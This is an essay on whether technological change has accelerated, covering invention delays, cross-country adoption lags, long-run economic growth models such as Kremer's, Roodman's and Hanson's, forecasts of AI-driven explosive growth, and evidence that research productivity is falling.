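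Crawford's best example of a late start is the computer. The Harvard Mark I, which used magnetic relays, was probably not much faster than a person with a mechanical calculator. ENIAC, which used vacuum tubes, was over 2,000 times faster than the Mark I at multiplication. Crawford concludes that nobody could have built a practical computer before the amplifying tube, which he dates to 1907. The wait until ENIAC in 1945 was therefore 38 years, or less if its 17,000 tubes had to be more reliable than the early ones.

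Arguing that something could have been invented earlier is harder, because one overlooked part can ruin the argument. Crawford wrote that the forerunner of the bicycle was made of wood and iron, both ancient materials. A reader pointed out that it reportedly also had brass ball bearings, which were much newer and may have been essential. Crawford was also puzzled that navies had no flag-based messaging system until the late 1700s, until he learned that sailors needed telescopes to read flags at a distance.

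Once an invention is possible, the wait for someone to make it depends on how many people are doing research, how much funding they have, how fast they communicate, how big the market is, and whether the invention breaks a taboo. In the 1600s, for example, many people frowned on labour-saving devices. Crawford compares invention to the motion of gas molecules, where each path is random but temperature and pressure make the overall pattern predictable. When demand is high and many people are capable of making an invention, the wait can be so short that several of them make it at nearly the same time.

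All of these factors change h in the formula. If h did rise after 1900, it may be because there were many more engineers and laboratories. With ten times as many people looking, an opportunity that used to wait a century might wait ten years, even if each person was no better at finding it.

Crawford isn't surprised when a recent invention had to wait many years, one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century several decades, or an earlier one centuries. The fifty-odd years between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and Watt's seem normal to him. So do the decade and more between Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin and its development into a drug, and the few years between popular smartphones and ride-hailing apps. A long wait puzzles him more for an invention that a major industry obviously needed, such as the cotton gin, than for one like the wheeled suitcase.

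This list of causes is sensible, but it can't test compression, because Crawford's idea of a normal wait already gets shorter over time. He says he can't immediately think of a gap his account doesn't explain. A commenter on his essay replied that an account that can explain any delay by social context is hard to prove wrong. To test it, somebody would have to estimate the market and the research effort for each invention without knowing how long it took, then check whether the estimates predict the wait. Crawford suggests that an economics student could fit such a model to data and pick out the inventions that were truly late.

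### How long countries took to adopt new technologies

An invention that only a few people use changes little, so the delay after invention also matters. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a particular country, for 15 technologies in up to 166 countries between 1820 and 2003.

The two economists had no register of first uses, so they inferred the dates from the shape of each country's usage curve. Leaving out the terms that adjust for income, their equation is

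ln(use) = A + b·t + c·ln(t − T)

where t is the calendar year, T is the year of adoption, and A, b and c are constants. The last term rises steeply just after T and then flattens. If the growth of use in a country is still slowing sharply, the country probably adopted the technology recently. A raises or lowers the whole curve and shows how heavily the country uses the technology, whenever it began.

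For steam and motor ships, the estimated adoption years are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Each is the adoption date that best fits the later growth of the country's merchant fleet, which can differ from the date of first use. Japan, for example, had steamships in the 1850s. In nearly a third of the 1,278 cases, this method put adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented, so Comin and Hobijn discarded those estimates.

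In the remaining cases, countries adopted technologies an average of 47 years after their invention, with a median of 35 years. The average is 45 years in the version Comin and Hobijn published in 2010. Railways and steamships took about a century to reach half of the countries, whereas personal computers and the Internet took less than 15 years. On average, a technology invented ten years later was adopted 4.3 years faster. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so adoption times began to shorten long before computers or post-war globalisation.

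Comin and Hobijn say the lag can't keep shrinking like this forever. If it was 15 years for the personal computer, which Fink, Menéndez and Raffo date to 1973 in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a straight line would take it to zero for technologies invented around 2008. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 2023 for newer technologies and found a lag of only two years for 4G mobile networks, which they date to 2009. The average lag across their 31 technologies and 139 countries is 41 years. It falls by about 0.7 per cent for each later year of invention in advanced economies and by 1.2 per cent in developing ones.

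The lag for 4G is short largely because the paper dates mobile networks from their first commercial launch, after the development work was over. It dates solar power from a laboratory cell in 1954 and electric cars from a General Motors prototype in 1973, and their average lags are 56 and 37 years. The lag for solar power would be much shorter if the paper had counted from the first large commercial plant.

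Recent average lags can also come out too short because they leave out countries that hadn't adopted a technology by the time the data ended. This matters little for the Internet, which had reached practically every country by 2023, but more for electric cars, for which the paper has data on only 26 countries. Neither problem seems large enough to cancel the trend. Even without the mobile networks, the average lag falls from 119 years for steam and motor ships to 51 for the telephone, 14 for the personal computer and 6 for the Internet. This is the best evidence so far that one part of technological change has been compressed.

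### Arrival and depth of use

A technology can arrive in a country and still be rare there. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) measured both the adoption lag and the intensity of use, which corresponds to A in the equation above, for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Over two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. On average, non-Western countries used a technology at 47 per cent of the Western level, after adjusting for income.

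Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in how technology spread account for about three quarters of the widening of this gap, mainly through slow adoption in the nineteenth century and less intensive use of adopted technologies in the twentieth. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an earlier paper by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries differ about five times as much in their use of a typical technology as they do in income per person.

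Fink, Menéndez and Raffo get a similar average, 53 per cent, for developing economies compared with advanced ones. By their estimates, developing economies use cars at about 24 per cent of the advanced level, telephones at 28 per cent and the Internet at 44 per cent. The figures for mobile networks are much higher, at 98 per cent for 3G and 135 per cent for 4G, which they take as evidence that poorer countries are leapfrogging older technologies.

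Part of that may be real, since many people in poor countries got a mobile phone without having had a landline. But the figures for mobile networks count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Coverage can't exceed 100 per cent of the population, so a poor country can nearly match a rich one and then come out ahead once the model adjusts for income. The figures for the Internet and personal computers count users and machines, and the gap in those figures is still wide. It seems fair to conclude that new technologies now reach most countries much sooner than they used to, but not that they change most people's lives that much sooner.

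### Dating technologies by their use

If use lags so far behind invention, a timeline of inventions is a poor guide to the technology people had at any given time. In *From innovation to use*, Edgerton (1999) argues that historians have confused technology with innovation, and that most of what they call the history of technology covers only new things. In *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, a review of *The Shock of the Old*, Shapin summarises the alternative view that old and new technologies exist side by side and the most significant are rarely the newest. For example, the world burns far more coal now than it did in the nineteenth century, the period usually associated with coal.

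As a simple version of Edgerton's proposal, the last column of the table adds the average lag from Fink, Menéndez and Raffo to the date of invention.

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag (years) | Average adoption date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 | 1896 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 1907 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 1900 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 1927 |
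| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 1931 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 1924 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 2010 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 1987 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1989 |
| 4G | 2009 | 2 | 2011 |

The inventions span 230 years, but the adoption dates span only 115. Spindles, railways and steamships were invented over a span of 46 years but reached the average country within about a decade of one another. Solar power and 4G were invented 55 years apart and reached it at almost the same time. The averages cover different sets of countries, from 25 to 73 depending on the technology, so the exact years mean little. But dating technologies by adoption clearly makes recent history look more compressed than dating them by invention.

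Edgerton would object that adoption is still a kind of novelty, and that widespread use comes later and lasts much longer. According to American Scientist's review of his book, almost every technology has alternatives that persist for decades and reappear in new combinations. If we date a technology by the whole period in which many people use it, nothing looks compressed, because the periods overlap. Cars, electricity, railways and telephones, for example, are all technologies of the 2020s. But someone has to decide how many users are enough, and nobody can date a technology's peak until its use has declined.

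His point also applies to invention itself. By the end of the twentieth century, he notes in *Invention*, General Motors and Ford were spending more on research and development than any computer or drug company. A timeline with one entry for the car, at 1885, leaves out everything this money bought. It would also leave out IR8, a dwarf rice variety that the International Rice Research Institute introduced in 1966, because it would list rice only at its ancient origin. Milestone lists therefore miss much recent invention as well as forgotten older inventions. The two omissions bias the apparent rate of invention in opposite directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

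### Deployment times and artificial intelligence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that deployment has become much faster. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026) argues that people forecast badly because they confuse four processes. Research ideas take 10 to 20 years, and sometimes much longer, to become solid laboratory demonstrations. Hype comes and goes within a few years. Large-scale deployment of a finished product typically takes 20 years or more, even for software, which costs nothing to copy, because businesses are slow to change how they work. Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of continuous deployment.

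One of his examples is the self-driving car. He first heard a talk about a car that could drive itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and he rode in a predecessor of Waymo's cars in 2012. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, which he calls tiny compared with the number of cars in the city. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he adds that one of his contributions to robotics, now about 40 years old, took thirty years to start becoming practical.

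A reader suggested that such cycles are getting shorter, perhaps to ten years with generative AI. Brooks replied that everyone in his examples had also wrongly thought that this time was different. His reply is too strong, because he chose his own examples, while Comin and Hobijn measured adoption across many countries and found that lags had been shrinking for two centuries. But their lags end when a country begins to use a technology, whereas Brooks's fifty years run until the technology has changed the economy. Nothing in the evidence on intensity of use suggests that this later stage has shortened as much.

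The early figures for AI show a similar difference. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023, a year after its release, and 800 million in October 2025. When the United States Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks, about 4 per cent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 per cent two years later. The Bureau has since widened the question to cover any business function, so its newer, higher figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

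In those two years the number of ChatGPT users grew eightfold, while the share of firms using AI grew less than threefold. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one covers people around the world and the other covers American firms. Still, the difference is what one would expect from Brooks's account. Anyone with a browser can try a chatbot immediately, while a firm has to decide which tasks to hand over, check the results and retrain its staff. The Census figure also shows little about how extensively firms use AI, because a firm that drafts a few advertisements with it counts the same as one that has rebuilt its whole business around it.

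## What long-run economic growth says about acceleration

Adoption figures show who uses a technology, but not how much more it lets them produce. World output shows this roughly, and can be measured without a list of inventions. If people get more food, cloth or steel from the same land and labour than their ancestors did, their technology has improved, whether through one famous machine or many small changes that no technology tree includes.

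For most of history, population measures much the same thing. Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence. When a new crop or a better plough raised the harvest, more children survived, and the population grew until income per person was back near its old level. In a post for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, David Roodman estimates world output in 10,000 BCE by multiplying 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year, which gives $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars.

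Neither measure tracks invention alone. Output can grow without any new invention, for instance when a country adopts existing methods. China's recent growth raised world output a great deal, but much of that growth came from technology that richer countries already had. Such catching up matters little over thousands of years, but over a few decades it can hide a change in the pace of invention.

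### From more people to more ideas and back

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model in which population and technology drive each other. It has four steps:

1. Output is Y = A·p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is the number of people and α is a constant below 1. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before.
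2. Population adjusts until income per person is at the level ȳ where births just balance deaths. This gives p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)).
3. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore make technology grow twice as fast: growth rate of A = g·p, where g is research productivity per person.
4. Better technology feeds more people, who have more ideas. Putting steps 2 and 3 together gives

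growth rate of p = g·p/(1 − α)

This is the hyperbolic growth that von Foerster had found without an economic theory behind it.

If α is two thirds, a plausible figure for farming societies, population grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms. Kremer's figures show population rising from 4 million to 150 million between 10,000 BC and 200 BC. With α at two thirds, technology would have improved only a little more than threefold over that period.

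Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population back to one million BC. He found that each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher. The last column of the table applies that rule to some of his dates.

| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth until his next date | Growth by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.005% | 0.002% |
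| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 0.003% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The rule works well from AD 1000 to 1960 but much worse before that. After 5000 BC, population grew about thirteen times as fast as the rule implies, and after 1000 BC, about five times as fast. Kremer suggests that the settlement of new land might explain the faster early growth. The regression still has a high R² (0.92) because the early growth rates are all so close to zero that even a thirteenfold error barely affects it. When Kremer gave the long early periods more weight, the slope stayed almost the same but the R² fell to 0.62.

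### Regions that the sea cut off

World population provides only one history to study, so Kremer also compared regions that had developed separately. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges, which nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the much smaller Flinders Island nearby. If these regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have had more advanced technology by 1500.

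The order matches the model's prediction. The Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas came second, with about 0.4. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology were unrelated to a region's size, the chance of the four surviving societies ranking in order of land area would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

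Odds of 1 in 24 are suggestive, but size may have mattered for other reasons. For example, a larger landmass has more plants and animals worth domesticating. The magnitudes also fit less well than the order. When Kremer set the model to match the Old World's density in 1500, it predicted only about a sixth of the density he had recorded for the Americas. The model also needed an effect of population on growth about six times as strong as in the world data. He lists several possible reasons, including errors in the population estimates and differences in land quality. The comparison is decent evidence that small, isolated populations fall behind, but it doesn't establish that growth is strictly proportional to population.

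### A single curve that ends in 2047

Roodman fitted one process to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Without its random part, his equation amounts to

growth rate of Y = s·Y^B

where Y is world output and s and B are constants. Growth is exponential if B is 0, and proportional to size, as in Kremer's model, if B is 1. Any B above 0 leads to infinity at some date T, because the solution is

Y = K/(T − t)^(1/B)

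where K is another constant. Roodman's projections imply a B of about 0.56, which means that an economy ten times as large grows between three and four times as fast. His estimate of T is 2047, give or take 16 years. The curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, ten times the level of 2007, and about $31 quadrillion at the start of 2046.

He added randomness because real history includes shocks such as the Black Death, and because he hoped it would make infinity possible but not inevitable. The randomness changed the timing. In one of his twenty simulated histories, growth exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it hadn't by 5000 CE. But when he started the model from actual output in 2019, the chance of never reaching infinity was 1 in 10⁶⁹. That calculation assumes the equation is right, so it doesn't account for the chance that the equation is wrong.

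Roodman tested the equation by fitting it to the data before a given date and comparing its forecast with what came next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, and the next two figures, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th. All four figures since 1990 were at low percentiles. The equation, which models growth as a single smooth process, therefore underestimates nineteenth-century growth and overestimates recent growth. Output has continued to fall short since his post. His curve implies a rise in world output of about two thirds between 2019 and 2026, but the actual rise has been roughly a fifth.

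Roodman still thinks the curve deserves attention, because it follows from ordinary growth theory if societies can invest in technology as they invest in factories. He imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, producing one unit of output. If all four double, the extra labour, capital and education double output, and the better technology doubles it again, to 4. There is now four times as much to invest, so in the next generation each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth wouldn't speed up like this if technology stood still.

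Roodman gives several reasons not to take the infinity literally. The best model of the past may not be the best model of the future, since technology may be able to progress only so far. An infinity usually means that a formula is being used outside the range where it is accurate, and that something it ignores has begun to matter. For instance, new technologies take time to spread, but the equation assumes they spread instantly. Growth can also use up natural resources, and when Roodman added these to a simulation, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the human economy is unstable and could surge or crash, which is a much weaker claim than predicting the date of an explosion.

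### Three phases and perhaps a fourth

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, reads the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with sudden changes between them. His article for a general audience, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives these figures:

| Phase | Doubling time | Doublings | Speed-up from the phase before |
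|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 9 | |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 by 2008 | about 60-fold |

Hanson suggests that the economy may have to reach a certain size, density or level of technology before it can grow in a faster way. By his measure, his combinations of exponentials differed from the data by less than 2 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola. But a sum of four exponentials has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has only two or three, so the closer fit is unsurprising.

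The fit also leaves the current phase uncertain. In the version Hanson prefers, industry will eventually double output every 6.3 years, and the world was halfway through the transition to that rate in 2020. That implies growth of about 5.5 per cent a year around 2020, but world output grew by about 3.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling in 19 years.

Hanson writes that if the pattern continues, a new phase would speed growth up by another 60 to 250 times, and output would double every week to every month. (Dividing 15 years by 60 and 250 gives three months and three weeks, but his shorter times fit the 6.3-year version better.) The change is already overdue, judging by the number of doublings in earlier phases. If he counts the growth of animal brains as an earlier phase, with 16 doublings, it should come by about 2075.

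Two transitions are very little evidence for predicting a third. Suppose a third happens, and all three speed-ups are independent draws from the same distribution. Each is then equally likely to be the middle one, so the chance that the new speed-up falls between the earlier two, 60-fold and 250-fold, is one in three. If the speed-ups also follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an 80 per cent range for the next one runs from about 3-fold to about 5,500-fold. That range would shorten a doubling time of 15 years to between five and a half years and one day.

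An analyst using this method in 1700 would have had only one earlier transition to learn from. Assuming another 250-fold speed-up, the analyst would have predicted that the doubling time would fall from 900 years to under four. It actually fell to about 15. Assuming that farming would last for nine doublings, as hunting did, would have put the arrival of industry about 1,800 years too late. In Hanson's own check, which used data up to 1900, one version forecast a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. But industrial growth was already under way in 1900, so that success shows little about whether anyone can foresee a new phase.

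In *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky writes that there is no strong reason to expect growth phases to follow a pattern, though he finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess. Hanson's phases seem to show that growth can jump to a much faster rate, but not when the next jump will come or how large it will be.

### What the ancient figures can support

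In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel examined the data behind these curves and found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. As far as he can tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC go back to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled the atlas that Kremer used, joked that they had occasionally pulled their early figures "out of the sky."

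Estimates of ancient output can't serve as a check, because they come from the same population figures. The economist Brad DeLong (1998) used Kremer's population data to build the output series that Hanson used. DeLong filled in missing incomes using a relation between income and population growth observed from roughly 1850 to 1950 (Hanson 2000). AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth in DeLong's data rises roughly in line with the size of the economy, but for ancient times this largely repeats Kremer's result.

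Whether population growth appears to accelerate after AD 1 can depend on the population estimate for that date. With Kremer's estimate of 170 million, population grew by about 0.037 per cent a year over the preceding ten thousand years and by 0.061 per cent a year from AD 1 to 1500, which looks like acceleration. But Kremer's appendix also includes a series by Colin Clark, with 256 million people in AD 14 and 427 million in 1500. On those figures, growth from AD 14 to 1500 was only 0.034 per cent a year, slightly slower than before AD 14.

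Garfinkel thinks a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration. He also argues that Kremer's model probably exaggerates how much early growth came from innovation, and that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one of its key values is estimated from newer data.

In the comments below the document, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but says this removes only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. He adds that three separate exponentials need many more adjustable numbers. They also fit badly after 1500, where the data are better and growth clearly kept accelerating. Another commenter finds sudden change more believable because there are concrete stories about what caused each revolution. Christiano answers that historians have too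 many such stories for the Industrial Revolution, and that many separate causes would add up to gradual change.

Christiano is right that the period after 1500 counts against a simple jump from one growth rate to another, but it is less decisive than he suggests. Such a change can take centuries, and growth would appear to accelerate throughout. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also gave Old World harvests a one-time boost in those centuries.

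Part of the disagreement is over whether the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, a narrower question than whether growth accelerates. Garfinkel tests this claim, which is a B of 1 in Roodman's equation. Rejecting it does not rule out Roodman's value of 0.56, and any value above zero still implies growth that goes to infinity. The data do establish, and both readings accept, that growth was far slower before farming than after it, and far slower before 1700 than in the twentieth century. Better curve-fitting is unlikely to decide between the two readings without better ancient data.

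### The break around 1960

The acceleration stopped within living memory. According to Roodman, population growth has halved since its peak in the 1960s. World output kept growing, but its doubling time stopped getting shorter. Hanson puts the doubling time at about 15 years for the second half of the twentieth century, and the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

Kremer's model explains the break in population if population is not assumed to adjust instantly. People can only have children so fast, so once technology improves faster than population can keep up, income per person begins to rise. Richer parents then tend to have fewer children, because their time is worth more and they spend more on educating each child. Birth rates therefore fell because of rising incomes rather than food shortages. Extra output goes into higher living standards and more machinery instead of more people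 who might have ideas.

When Kremer wrote, the statistical evidence for a break was mixed. One test found little sign of a break in 1970, while another found one in 1960. Decades of falling population growth have since confirmed that there was a break.

The fall in birth rates explains the steadier growth of output less completely. World population rose from 3.0 billion in 1960 to 5.3 billion in 1990. If the growth rate of technology were proportional to population, as in step 3, technology should have been improving about 77 per cent faster in 1990 than in 1960, and there is no sign that it was. Timing is also a problem, because fewer births in 1965 wouldn't have reduced the number of inventors until the late 1980s.

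A change to step 3, which Kremer takes from Charles Jones, removes much of the difficulty. The change assumes that a given percentage improvement takes more work as technology advances. Technology then grows steadily only if population keeps growing, and its long-run growth rate depends on how fast population grows, not on how large it is. With values that Kremer derives from modern and historical growth, technology grows twice as fast as population, so it improves by 2 per cent a year when population grows by 1 per cent. If population stops growing, technological growth eventually falls to zero.

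### Whether machines could restart the loop

For most of history, extra output supported a larger population, which produced more ideas. Falling birth rates broke the link between output and population. If machines could do the work of researchers, and investors could use the resulting output to pay for more machines, extra output would again lead to more ideas, and growth could accelerate again. Hanson points out that people could build such machines far faster than they can raise and educate children. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion. In a later report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour very effectively.

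This argument doesn't depend on hyperbolic growth resuming by a particular date. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano projects that the world economy will double in the ten years to 2035 and again in the next five. The first doubling would require growth of about 7 per cent a year, roughly twice the recent rate. Several more years of ordinary growth would be evidence against his dates, but they wouldn't show what would happen if machines could do research.

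If better data showed that ancient growth had not accelerated continuously, Karnofsky would still expect machines that could automate research to produce explosive growth, though with somewhat less confidence. That seems right, but the historical feedback loop depended on people, who could do every part of the work, from growing food to running experiments and teaching. Machines that did only some of a researcher's tasks would leave the rest to humans, whose numbers no longer rise with output.

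## Evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find

Falling birth rates have not yet reduced the amount of research. By the early 2000s the United States was putting more than twenty times as much effort into research as in the 1930s. If each researcher had still achieved as much, technology would have been improving more than twenty times as fast, but it was improving more slowly than in the 1930s. Economists study this gap with an idea production function, an equation for how much progress a given amount of research yields.

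### How progress depends on research effort

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the function has this form:

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. For a whole economy, economists usually measure it by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. S is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and α is a constant that sets the overall pace.

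The exponent λ describes the loss from working in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate of technology if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is one half, because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β describes how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves that rate, and if β is 3, each doubling cuts it to an eighth. If β were negative, each advance would make the next one easier, and even a fixed number of researchers would produce hyperbolic growth. In Kremer's basic model, λ is 1, β is 0, and S is the whole population.

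For growth to stay steady, S^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so

λ · (growth rate of S) = β · (growth rate of A)

Suppose λ is 1, β is 3 and technology improves by 1.5 per cent a year. Research effort then has to grow by 4.5 per cent a year, doubling every 15 years. By the time technology has doubled, after 46 years, there have to be eight times as many researchers. If their number stays fixed instead, the first doubling of technology takes 156 years and the second about 1,240. Progress never stops, but it slows down instead of compressing, because each doubling takes eight times as long as the one before.

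### Eighteen times the effort for the same progress in chips

Most recent growth models assume that a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested this assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculated that number by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college graduates, so money spent on laboratory equipment counts as the researchers it could have hired. They set λ to 1. If β were zero, research productivity would stay constant.

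The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a growth rate of 35 per cent a year. Keeping up that rate took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, an estimate based on research spending by several dozen chip makers and equipment suppliers. The figure depends on whose research is counted, and ranges from 8 to 26 across the industry-wide measures.

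The table gives other results from the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues. The crop figures count only research on better seeds, and the two disease figures measure effort by the number of published clinical trials.

| Measure of progress | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Maize yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
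| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Years of life saved, breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| US total factor productivity | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

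Some of these numbers depend heavily on how research is measured. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, the fall in research productivity for maize shrinks to 12-fold, and productivity for cotton rises. For all cancers together, research productivity fell almost fivefold per clinical trial but only 1.2-fold per publication. It had risen until the mid-1980s, so a field may get easier for a while before it gets harder. Still, an OECD review reports that broader measures of American farm technology also show a slowdown, which changes in climate or pests don't easily explain.

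The last row of the table shows that research productivity also fell when measured using total factor productivity, by half about every 13 years. This measure includes gains from new kinds of product as well as from better versions of old ones. It matters because a decline within every field need not mean a decline overall. Inventors may keep opening new fields as steam power, electricity and semiconductors each run short of improvements, which is how Kurzweil expects exponential growth to continue.

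The same data give a rough value for β, the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology. β is 7/35, or 0.2, for chips and about 3.4 for the whole economy. A doubling of chip density therefore cut research productivity by about 13 per cent, while a doubling of total factor productivity would cut it by about 90 per cent. Research on chips became much less productive because chip density doubled more than twenty times, with each doubling making further progress only slightly harder.

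Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell by around 10 per cent a year within listed American firms. This is weaker evidence because firms often join the stock market when they are growing unusually fast, and their growth would slow as they matured even if ideas were no harder to find.

### Whether the measures of effort are right

One objection is that dividing research spending by graduate pay may exaggerate the growth in research effort. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so graduate pay may rise more slowly than the pay of a researcher of constant ability. Bloom and colleagues address this in their 2019 online appendix by assuming that researchers' wages rose one percentage point a year faster. This changes β substantially, to 2.5, but research productivity in the whole economy still falls by 4.1 per cent a year, compared with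 5.1 per cent before the adjustment.

In a related explanation, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that as research takes a growing share of the workforce, it draws in people who are less suited to it, which lowers researchers' average productivity. Such a decline is real but lasts only while the share is rising.

The choice of λ matters more for the size of the fall. If λ is one half, a 23-fold rise in effort has the effect of less than a fivefold rise, and research productivity in the whole economy falls about 9-fold instead of 41-fold. Much of what looks like rising difficulty would then come from many people working on the same problems at once. This overlap would also limit what a sudden increase in research could achieve.

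The two effects are hard to separate. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) show in *Estimating Idea Production* that when effort and technology both grow steadily, only the ratio of λ to β can be estimated from their growth rates. They add that often no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. It may also be unclear which researchers to count. Bloom and colleagues left out the falling price of light because research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it, and they didn't know how to add up that research.

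These problems make any exact value of β doubtful, but they cast much less doubt on the basic finding that research effort rose many times over while growth rates did not.

### Whether percentage growth is the right test

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. That benchmark counts progress in doublings rather than in equal absolute steps, such as hundreds. Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

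Measuring progress by transistors added instead of percentage growth reverses the chip result. The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each researcher added over 100,000 times as many in 2014 as in 1971. The choice of measure matters much less in farming, where yields roughly doubled. Counting extra bushels would only about halve the measured decline. Total factor productivity roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so measuring absolute gains would reduce the 41-fold fall in research productivity to about 14-fold.

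Percentage growth is the right measure for judging whether living standards can keep doubling at the same pace, but it can't show that researchers are finding less in absolute terms.

### Whether growth measures ideas at all

Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth, which assumes that a useful idea always raises output. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) links patents to almost all private employers in the United States from 1977 to 2021, and examines separately how research spending relates to patents and how patents relate to growth.

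One study found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. A firm that doubled its research spending tended to get about 20 per cent more patents at the start of the period and about 39 per cent more by the 2010s. The link between a firm's patents and its growth didn't weaken, but the part of growth that patents didn't predict declined.

Patents are an awkward measure for these years because legal changes after 1982 made them easier to obtain. Fort and colleagues reply that if patents had just become worse, their link with growth should have weakened. They also found that breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, rose per research dollar too. The reply works well for the comparison between firms, since a change in the law affects all of them at once. It is less convincing for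 the rise in patents per dollar, which legal changes alone could have produced.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* proposes that the problem lies in markets. If plant breeders produced better seeds but farmers didn't buy them, yields would stagnate and the breeders would look unproductive. The essay cites evidence that the most productive American firms no longer gain market share from weaker rivals as they used to. That could explain slow growth across the economy, but not the chip result, because the number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on its maker's market share.

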